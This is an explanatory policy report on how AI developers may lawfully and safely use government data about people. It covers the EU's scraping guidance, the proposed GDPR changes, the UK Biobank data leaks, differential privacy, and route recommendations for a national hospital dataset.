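The scraping draft applies only to private organisations, and only where the data includes personal data. Developers first need a legal basis, and most rely on legitimate interest because consent is rarely practical. They must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, which became final on 10 November, warn against choosing this basis automatically because it seems less constraining.

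The balancing test takes account of people's reasonable expectations. The EDPB considers that people who make their own data public are more likely to expect others to reuse it. Patients and tram passengers did not publish their records, and many don't know that an agency did, so on this point a government file about individuals is harder to justify using than a blog. The EDPB also suggests leaving out personal data that people don't realise is accessible, such as names and addresses in an online register that anyone can search. Yet for accuracy it advises developers to prefer official sources such as a government registry. Developers could follow both suggestions by using registers for facts about companies and leaving out private individuals, but the draft does not include this advice.

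EU law generally prohibits processing health data, with limited exceptions. The EDPB thinks that a 2019 ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*, may help developers that collect such data incidentally, despite trying not to. They must filter out the data beforehand, delete whatever they find later, test the model's resistance to extraction and monitor its answers. A developer that copies a file of hospital stays while scraping millions of sites might be able to call the collection incidental, but one that deliberately downloads the same file can't. The exception may therefore be easier to use for developers with less control over their sources, though the duty to exclude sites that structurally contain sensitive data limits this advantage.

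The suggested filters are poorly suited to anonymised data because they detect telephone numbers, social security numbers and other values with a recognisable format, which the agency has normally removed already. A row with a birth year, a sex and a diagnosis would pass through them.

Patients may also struggle to use their rights. The GDPR doesn't require a developer to collect extra information just to work out whose record it holds. Tom would have to show which row is his, and so confirm the link the hospital tried to hide.

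A publisher can try to keep scrapers out, for instance with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. The EDPB expects developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping. But open data is meant to be available to everyone in machine-readable form, so an agency that blocks AI developers is no longer publishing open data in the full sense. People can also download the dataset by hand and post it on a site without such a notice.

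The UK regulator, now called the Information Commission, set out its expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, they broadly match the EU's but differ on documentation and sensitive data.

### The Council's rule on AI training

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR that would allow companies to train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states' draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed the article. However, they included a version of it, Article 88bis, in the position they adopted on 21 October 2026.

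*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes proposed rules under which companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Many already do this, but lawyers disagree about whether current law allows it. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, provide safeguards and respect objections. They could not deliberately collect health data or other sensitive data. If they found such data in their training material, they would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

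A new Article 25a would also affect government data. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a recipient that can't identify the people in it, but would become personal if the recipient passed it to someone who can. An agency that gave coded medical records to an AI developer could not treat them as non-personal for the developer just because it had kept the key. It would have to ask what other data the developer holds and who will use the model.

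The Council says it wants to simplify the rules for businesses, public administrations and citizens. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council presidency, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports. According to The Brussels Times, the Council also says it added safeguards to the exemption for sensitive data.

The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the provision "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's right to data protection, even when the data is decades old or the people were never customers. It adds that the rule would mostly benefit the large American companies that already hold the most data, and that its safeguards merely repeat existing GDPR duties.

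noyb is largely right about the safeguards, since people can already object when a company relies on legitimate interest. Its claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful goes further than Cornelißen's account, in which the balancing test remains. In practice much would depend on whether regulators and courts read the new article as a reason to decide that test in the companies' favour. For people in government files, the right to object is worth little either way, because few of them would know that a developer had their records.

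Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

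## Ways of giving AI developers access to government data

Governments want AI developers to use more public data. For weather records or company registers, an agency can publish better files. For data about people, most plans rely on controlled access, in which the agency decides who may use the data and what may leave its computers.

### What governments plan

The UK's National Data Library is a government programme to make public data easier to use for research and AI. According to Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, more than £700 million of public and charitable money is going into the library and a related Health Data Research Service. The government's AI plan names UK Biobank, a store of health data on half a million volunteers, as a resource the library should build on, so part of the programme concerns data about people.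 A separate UK-backed programme, Sovereign AI, is already paying a company to add immune data from 80,000 Biobank blood samples. The results will go back to Biobank for approved researchers, according to EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026).

In the United States, "AI-ready" data mostly means published files with better documentation and formats that software can interpret. The Commerce Department's January 2025 guidance on such data changes little for privacy because the files are already public. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for secure computing environments at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, where developers could work with restricted federal data. This data includes confidential survey and administrative records about people. The Genesis Mission, which a presidential order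 launched in November 2025, aims to train models on federal scientific data, mainly in fields such as energy and materials.

The EU has two laws on reusing public data. The Open Data Directive of 2019 makes most documents that public bodies already disclose free to reuse. The Data Governance Act of 2022 covers data that public bodies can't simply publish, including personal data, and lets them require users to work in a secure environment. The Digital Omnibus would repeal both laws and move their rules into the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, still includes the repeal in its title. Both laws remain in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text. Whether a particular file is anonymous would still depend on the GDPR.

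The EU is also building "data spaces", shared systems for exchanging data within a sector. The most important for privacy is the European Health Data Space, whose rules on research and AI training start to apply in 2029. Developers will need a permit, will have to work in a secure environment and may take out only anonymous results. The law also forbids them to re-identify anyone.

### Comparing the routes

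An agency can publish a file for anyone to download, or send developers a copy under a licence or contract. It can also let approved users analyse the records in a secure data environment, on a system the agency controls. Other options are to offer synthetic data, or to have a model trained inside the environment, with or without differential privacy, and release only the model.

| Route | Who can see individual records | What can leak | What users lose |
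|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | The whole file, permanently | Any detail removed before release |
| Licence or contract | The recipient's staff | Copies that recipients share, lose or keep | Very little |
| Secure data environment | Approved users | Records hidden in exported results | Their own tools, and freedom to add other data |
| Synthetic data | Agency staff | Near-copies of unusual people | Relationships the generating model missed |
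| Trained model only | Agency staff and approved developers | Memorised records | Any use the model wasn't built for |
| Model trained with differential privacy | Agency staff and approved developers | A limited amount about each person | Accuracy, especially for small groups |

An ordinary training step calculates how each example would adjust the model's weights, then applies the average. With differential privacy, the step also caps the size of each example's adjustment and adds random noise to the total before applying the average, so no single patient can change the model much. But the cap mostly affects unusual patients, whose records would otherwise cause the largest adjustments, and the noise obscures patterns in small groups.

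The loss of accuracy from differentially private training depends heavily on whether the model has already learned from other data. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trained a model from scratch to sort small photographs into ten categories. It was 81 percent accurate at ε = 8, whereas ordinary training on the same photographs exceeds 95 percent. For a harder task with a thousand categories, they started with a model already trained on a huge collection of other images. It reached 86.7 percent at ε = 8 and 83.8 percent at ε = 0.5, compared with 91 percent for the best model without privacy protection.

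The formal privacy guarantee is weak at ε = 8, where a 1 percent suspicion that someone is in the data can rise to 97 percent. The result at ε = 0.5 is more encouraging, because the suspicion can rise only to 1.6 percent and the performance loss is still about seven percentage points. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the images used to train the model earlier.

Differential privacy reduces performance more for language models. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a small model trained entirely with differential privacy at an epsilon of about 2, which performed roughly as well as models trained without it five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applies to each passage of about 750 words, so a patient who appears in many passages has less protection.

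Training accurate models with differential privacy may be even harder on hospital records. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2021) found steep losses in accuracy when they trained models this way to predict deaths in hospital and read X-rays. Large demographic groups also had a disproportionate influence on the predictions. An agency should therefore measure accuracy separately for small groups, since a model with good average accuracy can still fail them.

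It is unclear whether the US Commerce Department's ban on noise would cover a model trained this way, but the ban does not apply to agencies that hold hospital records.

### UK Biobank under contract

UK Biobank has used both contracts and a secure environment, and its experience shows how each can fail. It is a charity independent of government, and its volunteers agreed to share their data, but that data includes their National Health Service (NHS) records. From 2012, approved researchers could download records without names, addresses or exact birth dates. Their institutions signed a contract that prohibited sharing the data and required them to delete it when the project ended.

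This arrangement was useful to AI developers. In Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a member of the House of Lords recalls that his team held data on about 100,000 participants on its own servers, used it to develop software to detect an irregular heartbeat, and deleted it after publishing in 2020.

Other researchers were less careful, and some posted participants' records with the computer code that scientific journals often require them to publish. Biobank first found such a file in 2022. According to Rocher and Morley, it has since issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. Luc Rocher, who led the 2019 study behind the 99.98 percent estimate, has counted 198 exposures.

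In March 2026 the Guardian tested one of the exposed files. A volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, which were enough to find her hospital diagnoses (Digital Health, *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that one file contained diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

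A rough calculation shows why knowing someone's birth month and that they had the operation can be enough to single them out. Participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined, so their birth dates span about 35 years, or 420 months. A file on 400,000 of them has around 950 people per birth month. If one in a thousand had the operation, the attacker can expect to find about one match. Knowing when the operation took place would narrow the search much further.

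In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026), Biobank's chief executive replied that after 14 years there was no evidence of any participant being "unwillingly identified". He argued that the case was not a failure of Biobank's approach because the volunteer had chosen to provide the information.

Her consent made the test ethical, but it isn't why the test worked, since a former partner or colleague could easily know the same two facts. The charity's own inquiry put the rate of identification at fewer than one in 500,000 over 14 years, but that counts only the identifications the charity has heard about. But one successful search can't show how many of the 400,000 people a stranger could find.

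Collins described several measures that Biobank had taken by then, including compulsory training, a tool that checks code for participants' data before publication, and daily searches of code websites. Biobank had also stopped most downloads in 2024, when it moved researchers to a secure online platform.

### UK Biobank on its secure platform

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. UK Biobank (2026) reports that staff examined more than 160 listings. Most offered consultancy or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) said that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data on offer included month and year of birth, mental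 health and diagnoses, according to a Biobank statement quoted in medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026).

The platform prevented users from downloading Biobank's original files but let them download their own results unchecked. Biobank believes the people responsible altered the records and exported them as if they were results. In two cases, hospitals in China said that someone who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. In the third, Biobank traced a screenshot to one hospital's project and a dataset to another's, and had not explained the mismatch when it reported in June. Biobank could trace the data because it gives each project different codes for the same participants.

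Alibaba removed the listings, and Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But Biobank's account relies heavily on statements from the institutions, which it could not independently verify. Its monitoring had not detected any of the listings before the tip-off.

UK Biobank suspended the platform on 23 April and banned the institutions it held responsible. It promised to check everything that leaves the platform, audit whether old downloads have been deleted and commission research on re-identification. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, it will also control uploads. These controls could stop a user from uploading a list of named people to match against the records.

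Biobank estimates that checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system. In *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), the chief executive announced a phased reopening from September 2026, at first without downloads of results. He expected limited manual checks later in the year and an automated system by early 2027. The reopening was still in progress in December, when the University of Manchester invited researchers to a briefing on its next stages (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026). Biobank will not release participants' newly linked records from family doctors until the checks work.

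The platform can't recover copies of data that have already left it. Around 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher says that an audit can't reach files that have already spread online.

He recommends systems such as OpenSAFELY, which runs researchers' programs on NHS records without letting the researchers browse them. This would have made the April exports much harder, because a user who can't open the records can't copy them into a results file by hand. A program could still write records into its output, so the system has to check outputs too.

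Some AI work is hard to do in such systems. Louise Thomas, a professor of metabolic imaging at the University of Westminster, says that developing new ways to analyse medical images can take months of computing and isn't feasible on Biobank's platform, and she wants exceptions for this work. Biobank had already exempted about 200 institutions from its download ban, which shows how quickly a secure environment can go back to relying on contracts.

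Output checks are also harder to do on AI models, because a checker can recognise patient records in a table but can't see them in a model's weights. Biobank warns that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

### Which route for a national hospital file

Suppose a health agency in a country of 60 million people holds a year of hospital data covering 10 million stays, each by a different patient. The data has the same columns as the eight stays: birth date, sex, postcode and diagnosis. Several AI developers want to use it.

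The agency can rule out offering the full file as an open download. By the earlier estimate for postcodes of 10,000 people, 84 percent of patients would be unique, so anyone with a complete named list could look up the diagnoses of about 8.4 million people.

Publishing only the birth year, sex and first three digits of the postcode would help more here than it did with eight stays. In an area of 20,000 people, about 125 residents share each combination and around 21 of them were in hospital, so Tom's colleague would find 21 possible diagnoses instead of one. But few young men go to hospital, so some groups would have only a few patients, and most 30-year-old women who were in hospital may have been there to give birth. The agency would have to find and remove every exposed group, because the GDPR test depends on the most exposed person.

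Most developers don't need the individual rows. With only four columns, nearly everything a model could learn is how common each diagnosis is by age, sex and place, and a table of counts shows that directly. Suppose the agency publishes counts for 100 regions, ten age bands, both sexes and 100 groups of diagnoses. The 10 million stays would average 50 in each of the table's 200,000 cells. With differential privacy at ε = 1, each count would have a less than 3 percent chance of being off by more than three. The agency can publish this table openly for any use, including training chatbots.

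| AI use | Route |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions about hospital statistics | Open table of counts |
| Testing software that reads hospital files | Synthetic rows |
| Studying a rare disease | Secure environment, with checked results |
| Predicting which patients will return to hospital | Training inside the environment |
| General language model whose developer wants the rows | No access to rows |

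For software testing, the agency can generate artificial rows from the published counts without using the real records, so the rows reveal nothing about patients that the published table doesn't.

The table is unreliable for rare diseases. If a disease with 200 patients nationwide has its own column, those patients are spread over 2,000 cells. Adding up the cells also adds up their noise, so the total would usually fall between about 80 and 320. Researchers who study such a disease should therefore work with the real records in the secure environment and take out only results that staff have checked.

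To predict who will return to hospital, a developer needs several years of data and a code that links each patient's stays. Linking the stays turns the file into a set of histories like the Australian bills, so the developer should train the model inside the environment. By default, the agency should also keep the finished model there and let hospitals send it queries, because a dishonest developer could hide the whole file in the model and a check of the output would be unlikely to detect it. The four columns for 10 million patients would fit into less than 100 megabytes, while a model with 100 million weights can take up 400 megabytes.

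If a manufacturer needs to install the model in its own devices, the agency itself should train the model with differential privacy, treating each patient's whole history as one record, and test its accuracy for small groups before release. If the model is too inaccurate for patients with unusual illnesses, the manufacturer's devices can send queries to the agency instead.

The rows would give the developer of a general language model too little beyond what is in the table to justify the risks of training on them. The agency should refuse even if the developer offers to sign a contract. The EDPB treats contracts only as a supplement to technical protection, and Biobank had contracts with all of the roughly 700 institutions that have not confirmed deletion.
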